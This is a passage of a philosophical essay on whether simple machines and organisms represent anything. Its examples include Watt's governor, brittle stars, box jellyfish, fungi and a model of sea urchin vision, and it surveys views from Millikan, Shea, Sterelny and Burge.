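In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar case with a much older machine. A steam engine driving a mill should run at a steady speed, even though the load and the steam pressure keep changing. James Watt's governor keeps the speed steady with a vertical spindle that the engine turns. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. This partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows and the arms drop.

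A modern engineer might write a program for the task instead. It would measure the speed, compare it with a stored target, calculate how far to move the valve and then move it. Each step would pass a number to the next. The governor has no such steps, because the arms and the engine influence each other continuously. Van Gelder described the movement of the arms with an equation of this form:

θ″ = Ω² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r*θ′

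Here θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, θ′ is the speed at which that angle changes, and θ″ is its acceleration. Ω is how fast the spindle turns, *g* is the strength of gravity, *l* is the length of the arm, and *r* reflects friction.

If the spindle turns at a constant speed, the arms eventually settle. Then θ′ and θ″ are both zero, and for arms that have lifted away from the spindle, the equation reduces to

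cos θ = *g* / (*l*Ω²).

If a centrifugal governor's arms are half a metre long, they hang at about 44 degrees from the vertical at 50 turns per minute and about 60 degrees at 60 turns. You could therefore read the speed off the angle. Van Gelder replied that the angle matches the speed this neatly only when the governor has settled. The rest of the time, the arms are still responding to one change in speed while they cause the next. He thought this relation was too subtle to call representation.

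William Bechtel disagreed in 1998, claiming that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. The valve, as the consumer, responds to the angle, and this keeps the speed steady because the angle depends on the speed. On this view, the arms' delay is a possible source of error. If the engine suddenly jumps from 50 to 60 turns per minute, the arms stay near 44 degrees for a moment, and the valve lets in too much steam. The valve has to correct the current speed, which is a reason to count the old angle as wrong, though one could object that it correctly represents the speed a moment earlier. The robot's need for shelter was a similar reason to count a muddy signal as wrong.

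Tonneau suspects that van Gelder and Bechtel simply meant different things by "representation". Ramsey rejects all the main proposals for finding representations in systems of this kind. Still, Bechtel identifies a specific candidate, a state that varies with the speed and affects the valve.

The angle of the governor's arms is a candidate for representing the engine's speed, but there is no similar candidate for the regularities that the governor relies on. The governor only works because less steam makes the engine slower. If Watt had connected the arms to the valve the other way around, the engine would have raced or stalled. The engine's normal speed also depends on the length of the link to the valve. These two facts are in the governor in the same sense that "shelter is dark" is in the wired robot. Even if Bechtel is right that the angle represents the current speed, it doesn't follow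 that the linkage represents either fact.

### Signs without content

Bechtel assumes that a signal can have content if something uses it in the right way. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny this in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). As enactivists, they explain minds through an organism's activity in its surroundings, and they hold that the simplest minds have no content.

Hutto and Myin's argument starts from natural signs. Smoke goes with fire, so an animal that flees from the smell of smoke will usually avoid fires. But smoke isn't true or false. A state has content only if it presents things as being a certain way, so that it is correct if they are that way and incorrect otherwise. Hutto and Myin say that nobody has explained how correlation could produce correctness, and they call this the hard problem of content. An animal can respond to smoke because doing so saved its ancestors, without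 anything in it representing that there is a fire.

The usual solution appeals to function. If the smell of smoke triggers flight because this helped the animal's ancestors escape fires, fleeing from a smoke machine is a mistake. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution directs the response at fires, but not that this gives it content. A heart that stops beating also fails to do what evolution selected it for, but it isn't wrong about anything. They think content appears only with language and other shared practices, which give people standards for getting things right.

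If Hutto and Myin are right, a disposition can become out of date when the world changes, but it can't become false. This is a serious problem for the account of procedural representation in terms of history, which says that the disposition's content becomes false in that case.

The content of some states, such as the firing of a rat's navigation cells, seems to explain mistakes in a way that malfunction alone does not. Different wrong patterns of firing would send the rat in different directions, and we can't predict which direction just from knowing that the cells are malfunctioning. But a built-in disposition has only one setting. We can learn from the wired robot's disposition that it will seek the dark, but there are no other settings whose contents could explain different mistakes.

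### Things that are not there

Smoke, engine speed and the light in the tray all affect a system while it responds to them. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio thought that opponents of representation had relied too heavily on cases like these. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), they described two kinds of problem they called "representation-hungry".

Some problems involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. A person who plans next summer's holiday can't be responding to the beach, because the beach isn't affecting them yet. Other problems involve things that are present but share no simple physical feature. The valuable objects in a room might include a ring, a stamp and a painting, which don't have a colour, shape or smell in common. To treat them alike, a person needs some inner state that all of them produce and worthless copies don't.

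Philosophers often call the relevant ability *decoupling*. A decoupled internal state can guide behaviour when the thing it concerns is absent, or can guide behaviour in more than one way. Suppose the lookup robot records where it last found a dark box. Someone then switches off the lamp, leaving the whole tray dark, and the robot goes back to that place. Its sensors receive no information about where the box is, so the record must be guiding it. In the same situation, the wired robot stops.

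But a state doesn't represent something just because it keeps affecting behavior in that thing's absence. A stairwell light with a timer stays on for two minutes after someone presses the button, even if that person left after ten seconds. Something inside the timer keeps the light on after the person has gone, but few people would say that it represents them. The robot's record is a better candidate for representation because it specifies one place among many, and other routines could use it, for example to keep away from the box.

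In *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin argued more generally that the way people deal with absent and abstract things can't settle the dispute, because whether we need representations to explain it depends on whether we need them to explain simpler behaviour. An enactivist can agree that a past event must have left some lasting change in the animal and still deny that the change has content. Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld, in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* (2018), also tried to explain imagination and planning without content, as skilled ways of engaging with an environment full of tools, customs and other people.

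Degenaar and Myin are right that absence doesn't explain where content comes from. Someone who is sure that no physical state has content won't be persuaded by a state that persists when the lamp goes out. But absence does help with Ramsey's question, because the robot's record does a job that nothing outside the robot is there to do, and saying that the record stands in for the box describes that job.

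Clark and Toribio's argument therefore favors inner representations in general but does little to support procedural ones. If decoupling is what makes a state a representation, the robot's wiring is not one, because the robot can use what the wiring embodies only when there is light, and only for steering.

### Barad and the animal that is an eye

The philosopher Karen Barad uses the brittle star to argue against representation. In *Invertebrate Visions*, Barad writes, "Brittlestars don't have eyes. They are eyes." The animal's skeleton and nerves together make up its visual system. According to Barad, knowing is part of being a brittle star.

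The argument is against a familiar picture of knowledge, in which the mind is separate from the world and representations connect them. If this picture were right, an animal would need an inner copy of its surroundings before it could act on them. The brittle star escapes from predators and finds shelter, but its body itself detects them. It has no separate inner viewer to whom a copy could be presented, so there is no separate mind that representations would need to connect to the world.

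Barad thinks we created this gap ourselves. As *On the Dubious Merit of Ontologizing Bohr* describes Barad's view, we first divide the world into human subjects and material objects, and then have to explain how a scientist could know about hyraxes or coal deposits. Barad would instead start from whole situations in which observer and observed are not yet separate, and look at how a boundary between them comes about. The paper is critical of how Barad builds a theory of reality on the ideas of the physicist Niels Bohr.

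Barad's argument is about knowledge in general, which is a much broader subject than whether an animal has inner states with content. Someone could reject the picture of the mind as a mirror and still think that a rat's cells represent its location. Similarly, nobody thinks that a steam engine's governor contains a viewer who looks at a copy of the engine, and gears connect the two directly, but Bechtel can still say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. If Barad's argument works, it removes one reason to expect representations in the brittle star, but it doesn't rule them out.

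The crystal bumps that Barad took to be lenses probably aren't lenses, but this hardly affects the argument, since the brittle star's light sensors are still spread over its body. The more serious problem is that a visual system that covers the body still has parts. Light-sensitive cells respond to light, nerves carry signals away from them, and muscles move the arms. A state somewhere along this route could represent something even though no single organ collects all the signals.

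Joseph Rouse argues in *The Conceptual and Ethical Normativity of Intra-active Phenomena* that the brittle star has no "central processor" where representations could come between perceiving and acting. But a consumer, the part of a system that uses a representation, doesn't have to be central. If the signals to the wired robot's two motors represent anything, they can do so without a third part that reads both.

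Rouse still distinguishes the brittle star from a mere mechanism. An ocean current does nothing to keep itself going, and stopping makes no difference to it. A brittle star acts in ways that maintain its life, so its surroundings contain threats and opportunities for it. What it detects also depends on its needs. Rouse borrows an example from the philosopher Kathleen Akins, who argued that an animal's temperature sensors signal changes that matter for the animal's comfort or safety, rather than working like a thermometer.

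Rouse argues that a brittle star's behaviour can be abnormal or work out badly but can't be *mistaken*, because nothing the animal does has a meaning that could be incorrect. Rouse calls its situation "one-dimensional" because the only standard for its behaviour is whether it helps to keep the animal's way of life going. A person's statement has a second standard, truth, which it can meet or fail whether it helps or does harm. Rouse is therefore cautious in interpreting Barad's remark that a brittle star responds with "life-and-death stakes in getting it wrong", which sounds as if the animal can make mistakes.

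If Rouse is right, moving the wired robot's boxes under the lamp makes its behaviour unsuited to the tray but doesn't make the robot mistaken about shelter. This seems right for the wiring but less clear for the signals. Suppose the tray is equally bright on both sides and there is mud on the robot's left sensor. The robot turns left and, by luck, rolls into a box it would otherwise have missed. The signal "darker on the left" was false, and the robot found shelter because of it. Even in a machine far simpler than a brittle star, then, whether a signal is true and whether the behaviour succeeds seem to be separate standards.

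Rouse could reply that we are the ones applying the second standard. We can distinguish whether the signal was false from whether the result was good, but the robot can't, and nothing in it would change if it got lucky every time. On Rouse's view, an animal must be able to track this difference itself in order to represent anything, and as far as we know only humans can. Many philosophers consider this requirement far too demanding. Tyler Burge, for example, thinks that animals without language or concepts can perceive their surroundings accurately or inaccurately, whether or not they can tell which.

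## How little is enough for representation in simple organisms

If Burge is right that animals can see accurately or inaccurately without language, we still need to know which animals can do this, and whether a plant or a bacterium might represent anything. Philosophers have proposed several thresholds for representation. In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Ganson calls people who set the threshold low enough to include simple reflexes "liberals", and people who set it higher "chauvinists".

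### Whatever the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan's account of representation is one of the most liberal. It is a form of *teleosemantics*, which holds that what a state represents depends on biological functions, roughly what the parts of an organism evolved to do. On this kind of theory, an animal that flees from a smoke machine has made a mistake.

Millikan looks for a signal passing between a sender and a receiver, or consumer, that evolved to work together. The signal represents whatever must be true for the consumer's response to succeed in the way that made it evolve. Shea applies this to honeybees. Suppose bees that watch two seconds of vertical waggling fly 400 metres toward the sun. They evolved to do this because there was often nectar at that spot, so the dance means there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. The flight also needs gravity to stay constant, but Millikan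 excludes background conditions like this from what the signal represents.

The signal can be wrong most of the time. Suppose fleeing uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, being caught does harm equal to losing 100, and fleeing always saves it. Fleeing is then the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 100, so an alarm that is false nine times out of ten is still well worth having. On Millikan's account, the alarm means "predator" every time, because fleeing helps only if there is one. A theory on which a signal means whatever usually accompanies it would instead imply that the alarm means "no predator".

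Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, use Millikan's account to answer Hutto and Myin, who doubted that correlation and function were enough for truth and falsity. Mann and Pain agree that correlation can't produce truth, since it is a relation between kinds of thing, such as smoke and fire. But in Millikan's account, content comes from a rule that pairs each signal with the condition its receiver needs on that occasion. A particular bee dance either matches the location of the nectar or doesn't, however well dances and nectar locations correlate overall.

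A bee's dance can be wrong by 50 metres or by 200, and the size of the error predicts where the other bees will end up. This makes a bad dance different from a heart that stops, though Hutto and Myin could still compare the two.

On this account, many simple reactions involve representations. For example, sticklebacks attack things with red bellies, because rival males have red bellies in the mating season. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, explains why teleosemanticists should say that the brain state behind the attack means something like "there is a rival male". One mechanism evolved to produce this state when a red belly appears, and another evolved to respond to it by attacking. The account doesn't count every useful part of the body as a representation, though. Mann and Pain point out that the heart has the function of pumping blood, but the heart and blood are not a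 sender and a signal.

Critics object that Millikan's account also includes bacteria. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. They swim along the field, down and away from the surface oxygen that would poison them. You can lure them to the surface with a bar magnet. On Millikan's account, the position of the inner magnets seems to represent where the safe water is, and the bar magnet makes this representation false. Burge thinks it is simpler to say that the bacteria react to a magnetic field, and de Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, agrees. Once we know what they react to and why this usually helps them, adding that they have made a mistake explains nothing more.

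Artiga notes that scientists often talk as liberals do, as when they call activity in the retina the first representation of what the eye receives, but admits that this may be just a manner of speaking. A better reply for liberals is that the same objection would count against human beliefs. A complete account of someone's neurons might explain every movement of their arm without mentioning what they believe, but few people would conclude that they have no beliefs. So critics who find a biochemical explanation of what the bacteria do must also show that it leaves nothing out.

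### Explaining why a reflex works

Ganson thinks it leaves out why the behaviour succeeds. The argument is a reply to the philosopher Fred Dretske, who considered predators that instinctively avoid brightly coloured, poisonous frogs. The predators can't learn this by trial and error because the first trial might kill them. Suppose the poisonous frogs disappear, leaving only harmless mimics. A predator's visual state now carries no information about poison, but the predator still avoids the mimics. Dretske concluded that the information had never controlled the behaviour. He thought learned responses were different because they usually fade when nothing reinforces them.

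Ganson accepts that the information doesn't produce the predator's movements, but holds that it explains whether they benefit the predator. If 80 of every 100 bright frogs are poisonous, 80 percent of the predator's refusals save it from a dangerous meal. If only 20 are poisonous, 20 percent do. The two cases differ only in what the colour indicates, not in the predator's nervous system or in how the frogs look.

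Similarly, some animals ovulate when they smell a male's pheromones. Ovulating then only helps if a male is nearby, so its success depends on the male's presence as well as on the smell. The argument is harder to apply to another of Ganson's examples, the shrinking of pupils in bright light. The light that triggers this reflex is almost the same as the condition the reflex has to suit, so we can't easily change one without the other.

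Arnellos and Moreno (2021), in *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, object that in cases like the frogs, the environment explains the success and the animal's inner state does not. The fact that most of the bright frogs nearby are now harmless does seem to explain why the predator is missing meals. Ganson could say that this fact affects the predator only because a state inside it links bright colours to avoidance. That is true, but we could still describe the state as a link without saying that it has content.

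Ganson also sets aside the problem of error. Even if the argument works, it shows only that information explains success, and we would still need something like Millikan's account to say when the predator's state is false. That state probably can't stay false forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mentions that penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight. Likewise, if the harmless frogs stayed for long enough, the predator's reaction would presumably lose its function, and its visual state would stop being about poison.

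### A flower with two sensors

Shea agrees with Millikan that functions matter but thinks her account is too demanding in one respect and not demanding enough in another. It is too demanding because it requires a consumer that takes in representations and produces behaviour. In a brain, signals run forward, backward and sideways between many areas, so it is hard to identify any one part as the consumer.

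An account of representation is too permissive if it says only what must be true for behaviour to succeed, without explaining how the system succeeds. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compared this to explaining a sleeping pill's effect by its power to send people to sleep. Shea therefore requires that the system *exploit* a relation between its inner states and the world, such as a correlation or a map-like correspondence. For example, the system might reach food because one of its states correlates with the food's location.

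The system must also perform a task, in Shea's sense. A task is an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning from different inputs and in different circumstances. The outcome must have a history that explains why the system keeps producing it. This history can be evolution, learning from feedback, a contribution to the organism's survival, or deliberate design.

Shea illustrates robustness with plants. Suppose a plant closes its flowers in the evening because the air gets cooler. It has only one cue, so it represents nothing. If the plant also responds to fading light, it has two ways of detecting the evening, and Shea thinks some of its internal processes could then represent the time of day.

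If the plant closes its flowers only in response to cooling, we can replace "it is evening" with "it has got cooler" throughout the explanation and lose nothing. If it also responds to a second, quite different cue, the explanation has to mention evening, because that is the useful thing the two cues have in common. A seedling that grows upward by sensing gravity fails this test, as do the bacteria with magnets, even though growing upward helps the seedling only because there is sunlight above.

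But a second sensor seems a very small step from merely reacting to representing. The state behind the closing flowers could also just mean "cool or dark", which is the disjunction problem again. Shea can answer that the plant closes its flowers because this has been useful in the evening, so evening is what matters to the explanation. He also accepts that a system can meet his conditions for representation even if its contents explain very little. By his account, a thermostat that measures both sunlight and heat would have contents if someone designed it to keep a room at a steady temperature, but mentioning them would hardly improve on a description of how it works.

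All these functions depend on history, which leads to a puzzle. Lightning strikes a swamp and creates Swampman, an exact copy of a living person. Swampman would behave just like the original but has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's account nothing in him represents anything. Shea thinks this is right for the first moment, because nothing Swampman does counts as success yet and content would explain nothing. But Swampman acquires a history of his own as soon as he starts learning and keeping himself alive, and Shea thinks even a short history is enough for him to have representations.

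### Cockroaches and leopards

Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, sets a higher threshold. Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* describes Sterelny's example of the cockroach, whose hair cells respond to gusts of air and make it run. Enough gusts near a cockroach's head come from predators that running is a good policy. Sterelny calls this a detection system because one cue triggers one behaviour.

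Detection systems do badly when cues become unreliable. Other organisms may produce misleading cues, or the environment may change, as it did for moths when people started lighting candles. Sterelny describes two improvements. An animal can combine several cues, which he calls robust tracking, or it can respond to the same thing in several ways, which he calls response breadth. An animal with both can have a decoupled representation, a lasting state that depends on several sources of information and can influence more than one behaviour.

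Shea's flower fails this test because its only response to the evening is to close. A monkey might pass if it can recognise a leopard by its spots or its growl, and can then either climb a tree or warn its relatives. "There is a leopard" is a good description of the state that the spots and the growl have in common, whereas no single stimulus or response describes it. The monkey could pass even if the leopard is in view the whole time. Ganson points out that a state can be decoupled in this sense without being *detached*, which means also being able to work when the thing it concerns is absent.

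Ganson objects that biologists who study animals' senses routinely explain reflexes by the information they use, and that requiring decoupling would make many of these explanations mistaken. But Sterelny could let biologists keep talking about information and deny only that it amounts to representation.

Sterelny's threshold also raises the question of how much an animal can do without meeting it. Spurrett argues that it can do a lot, using an example from computer science called *model-free reinforcement learning*. A program stores a number for each action in each situation, which is the reward it expects. If it expects 4 and gets 10, it might move its estimate a tenth of the way toward the result:

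4 + 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 4.6

After many trials, such a program can choose very good actions without any model of how one situation leads to another. Spurrett concludes that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. But he warns that programmers often solve the problem of perception for the program. A program that learns chess this way usually receives the position of every piece and doesn't have to tell a bishop from a pawn by looking. So it may still depend on representations of the current position, even if it has no representation of how the game works in general.

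Preferences might be another kind of representation, one that influences what a system does without describing the world. Ward (2026) calls these directive states and proposes a decoupling test for them too. Under this test, a directive state is a representation only if the way it brings about an outcome can be separated from the system's behaviour.

### Clocks and maps

Another proposal is that representations have to be structural, meaning that their structure matches the structure of what they represent, as in the rat's inner map that Ramsey accepts. By the definition in Artiga (2026), the system must also use this match to carry out a task. The proposal is meant to exclude simple detectors. Part of its appeal is that it makes error easy to understand, since a map can match a place well or badly.

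Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that structural representations and detectors are the same thing. A fuel gauge, which seems to be a mere detector, has the kind of structure that a map has, only much simpler. Its needle sits higher when there is more fuel, so the order of its positions matches the order of the fuel levels. Even a detector with two settings has a structure that matches the presence and absence of what it detects.

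Morgan also argues that plants have structural representations, and their internal clocks are a good example. A plant's clock cycles through chemical states in step with day and night, and the plant can use it to prepare for dawn before there is any light. The clock keeps running for a while in constant darkness, so it can guide the plant's behaviour even when what it tracks is absent.

Morgan concludes that structural representations may be genuine representations but aren't distinctively mental, and that we need a richer idea to explain memory and imagination. This objection is serious if the threshold is meant to mark where minds begin, but less so if we only want to know which things represent. If someone flies a plant across several time zones, it will open its leaves at the wrong hour, and it seems reasonable to explain this by saying that its clock is wrong.

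### The same thing under different conditions

Burge has the strictest threshold of these. He thinks that perception begins with *perceptual constancy*, the ability to respond to the same external property although the stimulation it causes varies. For example, an object of width *w* at distance *d* fills an angle of

2 × arctan(*w* / 2*d*)

at the eye. When a deer is twice as far away, it fills about half the angle, but a tiger that is stalking it still sees an animal of the same size. Without constancy, Burge argues, an animal's states depend only on the stimulation that reaches it, and there is no reason to say that they are about anything further away. He calls such states mere registrations of information. His threshold admits the tiger and excludes the bacteria, whose behaviour depends only on the magnetic field where they are.

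Burge also thinks functions can't explain accuracy, because evolution favours usefulness rather than accuracy. An animal that flees from a predator that isn't there has made a mistake, but its tendency to flee may be working as it should.

De Sá Pereira accepts that perception requires constancy but replies that constancy has a function. Hunters evolved to keep track of prey through changes of distance and light because they could hardly catch anything otherwise. He notes that a tiger succeeds in about one hunt in five, and one small wildcat in 60 percent. The tiger may see the deer accurately in the other four hunts, so accurate vision doesn't guarantee success in a single hunt. The two only need to go together often enough for evolution to favour accurate vision. Constancy is also central to the philosopher Peter Schulte's teleosemantic theory, which uses it to explain why visual states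 represent objects rather than the light that reaches the eye. PhilArchive lists a forthcoming paper by Lance Balthazar that challenges Schulte's theory with examples from colour vision.

One problem with Burge's threshold is that constancy may be too easy to build. The weighing parts of an electronic scale respond slightly differently to the same weight when they are warm, so the scale may have a temperature sensor to correct for this. It then gives the same reading for the same weight even though the signal from its weighing parts varies, but nobody thinks it perceives the weight.

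We can compare four of the thresholds by applying them to the same cases, although the thinkers themselves don't discuss every one:

| Case | Millikan | Shea | Sterelny | Burge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bacterium that follows its magnets | yes | no | no | no |
| a cockroach that runs from a gust | yes | no | no | no |
| a flower that senses both cold and dark | yes | yes | no | probably not |
| a tiger that stalks a deer | yes | yes | yes | yes |

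Structural representation has no column because, if Morgan is right, it might let in all four.

### A jellyfish among the roots

Arnellos and Moreno looked for the simplest animal that passes Burge's test and chose the Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*. It is about the size of a fingernail and hunts tiny crustaceans between mangrove roots, which can damage its delicate body. It has no single brain, but four small knobs called *rhopalia* hang from its bell, each with six eyes and about a thousand nerve cells. When a root comes into view of a rhopalium's lower lens eye, that rhopalium takes control of the swimming muscles, and the animal turns away.

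In the experiments that Arnellos and Moreno rely on, the jellyfish did not respond when the whole scene darkened as much as an obstacle would darken it. So, like the brittle stars that found the balanced pattern, they were using differences within the scene. They turned away sooner and more often when an obstacle was dark and vertical. Their eyes are out of focus, and the retina apparently filters out fine detail and rapid change. This leaves mostly large, slow, upright things, most of which are roots in a mangrove swamp.

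Arnellos and Moreno think the retina combines its signals into a single pattern of activity that represents the obstacle. They argue that a representation needs constancy, decoupling and structural similarity, and that this pattern involves all three.

The evidence offered for constancy is that the jellyfish ignores a root 2 centimetres wide when it is far away but avoids one only 1 centimetre wide when it is very close. A simple trigger could produce this behaviour, despite the claim that it couldn't, if it responded to anything that filled about 25 degrees of the eye's view, which is roughly the size at which the animals react to dark objects. Such a trigger would respond to a 2-centimetre root from 4.5 centimetres away and to a 1-centimetre root from 2.25 centimetres.

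Arnellos and Moreno's other evidence is better. The jellyfish seems to judge distance by contrast, because things look fainter through more water. Suppose the contrast of a black root halves with every 5 centimetres of water. A root 2 centimetres wide at 5 centimetres and one 4 centimetres wide at 10 centimetres fill the same angle, but the near one has a contrast of 0.5 and the far one 0.25. An animal that combines contrast with angle can therefore avoid the near root and ignore the far one. As Arnellos and Moreno say, this is a primitive sort of constancy, though a single nerve cell that adds the two signals might be enough to produce it.

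The argument for decoupling is weaker. The retina takes more than a tenth of a second to combine its signals, so the resulting pattern doesn't follow the light from moment to moment. But a stairwell timer also separates an effect from its cause, and for much longer.

Arnellos and Moreno argue that the pattern is structurally similar to the root because parts of it correspond to the root's size, shape and contrast. If murky water makes the pattern more like one for a pale, slanting object, the animal turns later and is more likely to hit the root. The similarity would then explain success and failure, which is what Ramsey wants a representation to do. However, nobody has recorded these patterns. Arnellos and Moreno infer them from behaviour, which could also come from one signal that gets stronger when things are larger, darker or more upright. Such a signal would be more like a gauge than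 a map, and that difference matters unless Morgan is right that the two are the same.

They contrast the box jellyfish with another jellyfish, *Aglantha digitale*, which escapes when hair-like cells detect vibrations in the water. They think *Aglantha* represents nothing because it always responds in the same way to a given vibration, while the box jellyfish responds differently to the same root at different distances. But a fish presumably causes weaker vibrations from further away, so *Aglantha* should also respond differently to the same fish at different distances. Any deep difference between the two animals has to come from how the box jellyfish combines its cues.

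### Bumping into things and learning from it

Box jellyfish can store memories and learn associations, as biologists led by Jan Bielecki and Anders Garm found in 2023. Arnellos and Moreno had written in 2021 that they couldn't. Learning helps the jellyfish because the relation between contrast and distance changes with rain, algae and waves, as the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) explains. If the contrast of a black root halves every 20 centimetres, a contrast of 0.5 means that the root is 20 centimetres away. If it halves every 2 centimetres, the same contrast means that the animal is about to hit the root.

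Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* describes how Bielecki's team put 12 jellyfish in a round tank with pale grey and white stripes on the wall and filmed them for about seven minutes. At first they swam into the wall, as if the grey stripes were distant roots. By the end, their average distance from the wall had grown from about 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres, and their collisions had fallen from 1.8 to 0.78 per minute.

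The team then cut off some rhopalia and placed them in front of a screen. Whenever pale bars appeared, they gave the rhopalia a weak electric pulse to imitate a collision. The rhopalia had ignored these bars before, but after training they sent the signals that normally make a jellyfish dart away. This makes it unlikely that the swimming animals had just got tired. It also suggests that a single rhopalium can learn, although steering takes more than one. In *Velarium control and visual steering in box jellyfish*, animals with three rhopalia still responded to the direction of what they saw, but animals with only one did not.

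*Associative learning* (2023) says that nobody had convincingly shown associative learning in Cnidaria, the group that includes jellyfish and sea anemones. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs was more cautious. He told Science News that there were few animals and their performance varied a lot.

The result supports Arnellos and Moreno's case because the animal made a recognisable mistake. It treated a nearby wall as distant, bumped into it and then stopped making that mistake. This is hard to describe without saying that the animal misjudged the distance, though a determined sceptic could say only that it turned too late.

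But the experiment also introduces a second thing the jellyfish might represent. Arnellos and Moreno are concerned with a passing state, "there is an obstacle close by now", whereas the animals learned a regularity, "faint stripes are close", which may exist only as stronger connections between nerve cells. The experiment doesn't show that this regularity has its own vehicle. A jellyfish could represent the obstacle in front of it and hold the regularity only procedurally, much as Spurrett's chess program could represent the board without any model of the game.

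### Slime moulds and fungi

*What comparative biology reveals about the explanatory role of representations*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that the jellyfish's learning requires representation but that the feeding of the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* does not. The slime mould has no nerve cells. Given several foods with different nutrients, it adjusts how much it takes from each to suit its needs, so people often say that it makes decisions and has nutritional targets.

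According to the abstract, we can explain this by how the mould grows, how fast it absorbs different nutrients, and continuous feedback between the mould and its food. For instance, if a mould that lacks protein absorbs protein faster and grows more where it does so, it will end up eating more protein even though nothing in it represents a balanced diet. The jellyfish is different because a past collision changes a specific part of its nervous system, and this change later guides it around obstacles it hasn't hit. The abstract concludes that the need for representations arises with neurons.

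Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, considers organisms without neurons that seem to remember. A fungus's network of fine threads may regrow toward the place where it once found food, even after someone has moved it. Cells that have survived stress can also stay prepared for it through several divisions. Šekrst calls this memory, and even a minimal kind of cognition, but denies that it involves representation. On her view, past events have changed the fungus in ways that help it survive, and no part of it has to correspond to the food or the stress.

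For Šekrst, a lasting change in a fungus counts as memory only if the fungus uses it to adjust what it does, in response to feedback and in ways that help keep it alive. A bent branch doesn't qualify, because the bend is a trace of an old force but does nothing to regulate the tree's life.

These two arguments are in tension. If the jellyfish needs a representation because a past event changed it and the change guides its later behavior, then the fungus seems to need one too, and having neurons can't be the threshold for representation. If Šekrst is right that such a change can guide a fungus without representing anything, it might do the same in a jellyfish. The abstract's argument depends on more than a lasting change, including learning that is specific to a stimulus and takes place in a particular part of the body. But those are reasons to expect a distinct vehicle, and a fungus might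 have one too.

Šekrst's requirements for memory are also close to Millikan's requirements for representation. Both require an inner state that guides current behaviour and is explained by its past usefulness. Someone with a liberal view of representation could accept almost everything Šekrst says about fungi and add that the trace represents where the food was. The disagreement is mostly about whether a state that guides behaviour because of its history can be *wrong* or can only stop being useful, rather than about what fungi do.

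The fungus is at least a better candidate for representation than the wired robot's steering, which has only one setting. The fungus's trace could have pointed in other directions, and each would have led to a different mistake if the food had gone. We would learn more by finding out what the trace is. If it is a local chemical state, and changing that state makes the fungus regrow to the left instead of the right, it works much like a record of where the food was. But the fungus may regrow on one side only because it already has more threads there, in which case its memory is similar to the bend in the branch.

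## Testing the brittle star for representation

A brittle star that heads toward a dark patch of reef must differ internally from one that heads the other way. Recording from a brittle star's nerves while it walks is hard, so researchers looking for this difference have mostly guessed at a mechanism, built it in a computer or a robot, and checked whether it behaves like the animal. If it does, the mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, but the animal may use a different one. Models can therefore suggest where to look for a representation, but they can't show that the animal has one.

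### From light on the skin to a direction

The most detailed model of how such an animal could steer by sight concerns a relative of the brittle star, the long-spined sea urchin *Diadema africanum*. It has no eyes or brain either, only five radial nerves and a ring that joins them around the mouth. Li, Kirwan and colleagues (2023), in *A model of decentralized vision in the sea urchin Diadema africanum*, simulate how light on the urchin's surface could turn into a direction of movement:

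1. The light receptors form five bands, one along each radial nerve. Each receptor faces outward and takes in about 30 degrees of the surroundings. Its response is the average brightness of what it takes in, with the middle counting most.
2. The receptors suppress the nerve cells in their own band, so these cells fire less in the light.
3. The nerve cells excite one group of cells in the ring, which suppresses a second group. Light weakens this suppression, so the second group fires *more* on the bright side of the animal.
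4. Cells in the second group also excite their neighbours. Signals from different bands therefore mix, and the ring ends up with a profile of activity that is high in some directions and low in others.
5. The profile sets the direction of movement.

The cells of the nerves and the ring turn input into output along an S-shaped curve,

S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(x − c))),

where x is the input, β sets how steep the curve is, and c is the input at which a cell fires at half its maximum rate. With the team's settings, and leaving out the excitation between neighbours, a radial nerve cell fires at 97 percent of its maximum in darkness and at 8 percent in full light. The ring cells in the second group then fire at about 1 percent and 96 percent.

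For the last step, Li and colleagues give each of these ring cells an arrow. It points in the direction from which light excites the cell most, and it is longer when the cell fires faster. Adding up the arrows gives

V = Σ rᵢ (cos φᵢ, sin φᵢ),

where rᵢ is the firing rate of cell *i* and φᵢ is the direction of its arrow. If V is long enough, the model urchin walks the way it points. Otherwise it walks in a random direction.

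For example, suppose there are only five ring cells, evenly spaced. Two neighbours fire at 0.9 and the other three at 0.4. The 0.4 that all five share cancels out, which leaves two arrows of length 0.5, each 36 degrees from the midline between them. Their sum points along that midline and has a length of

2 × 0.5 × cos 36° ≈ 0.81.

Li and colleagues compared the model with an earlier experiment, in which real urchins walked from the middle of a round arena to its wall. The urchins headed for a balanced pattern 69 degrees wide but not for one 29 degrees wide, and it was unclear whether they headed for a plain black bar 40 degrees wide. The model reproduces these results well, showing a significant tendency to head for the target only with the widest pattern. But the team used the same results to match the model to the animals, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction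 would be.

Two stages of excitation would explain the arena results just as well as the two stages of suppression. Li and colleagues preferred suppression because of older surgical experiments on another sea urchin species. Yoshida removed four of the five bands and put the animals in dim light, and most of them walked toward the wounded side. If the radial nerves normally suppress the ring, removing them would end that suppression on the wounded side. Yoshida also cut a single radial nerve near the ring and placed the animal between two lights. It did not walk toward the cut nerve, which suggests that signals must reach the ring to steer the animal.

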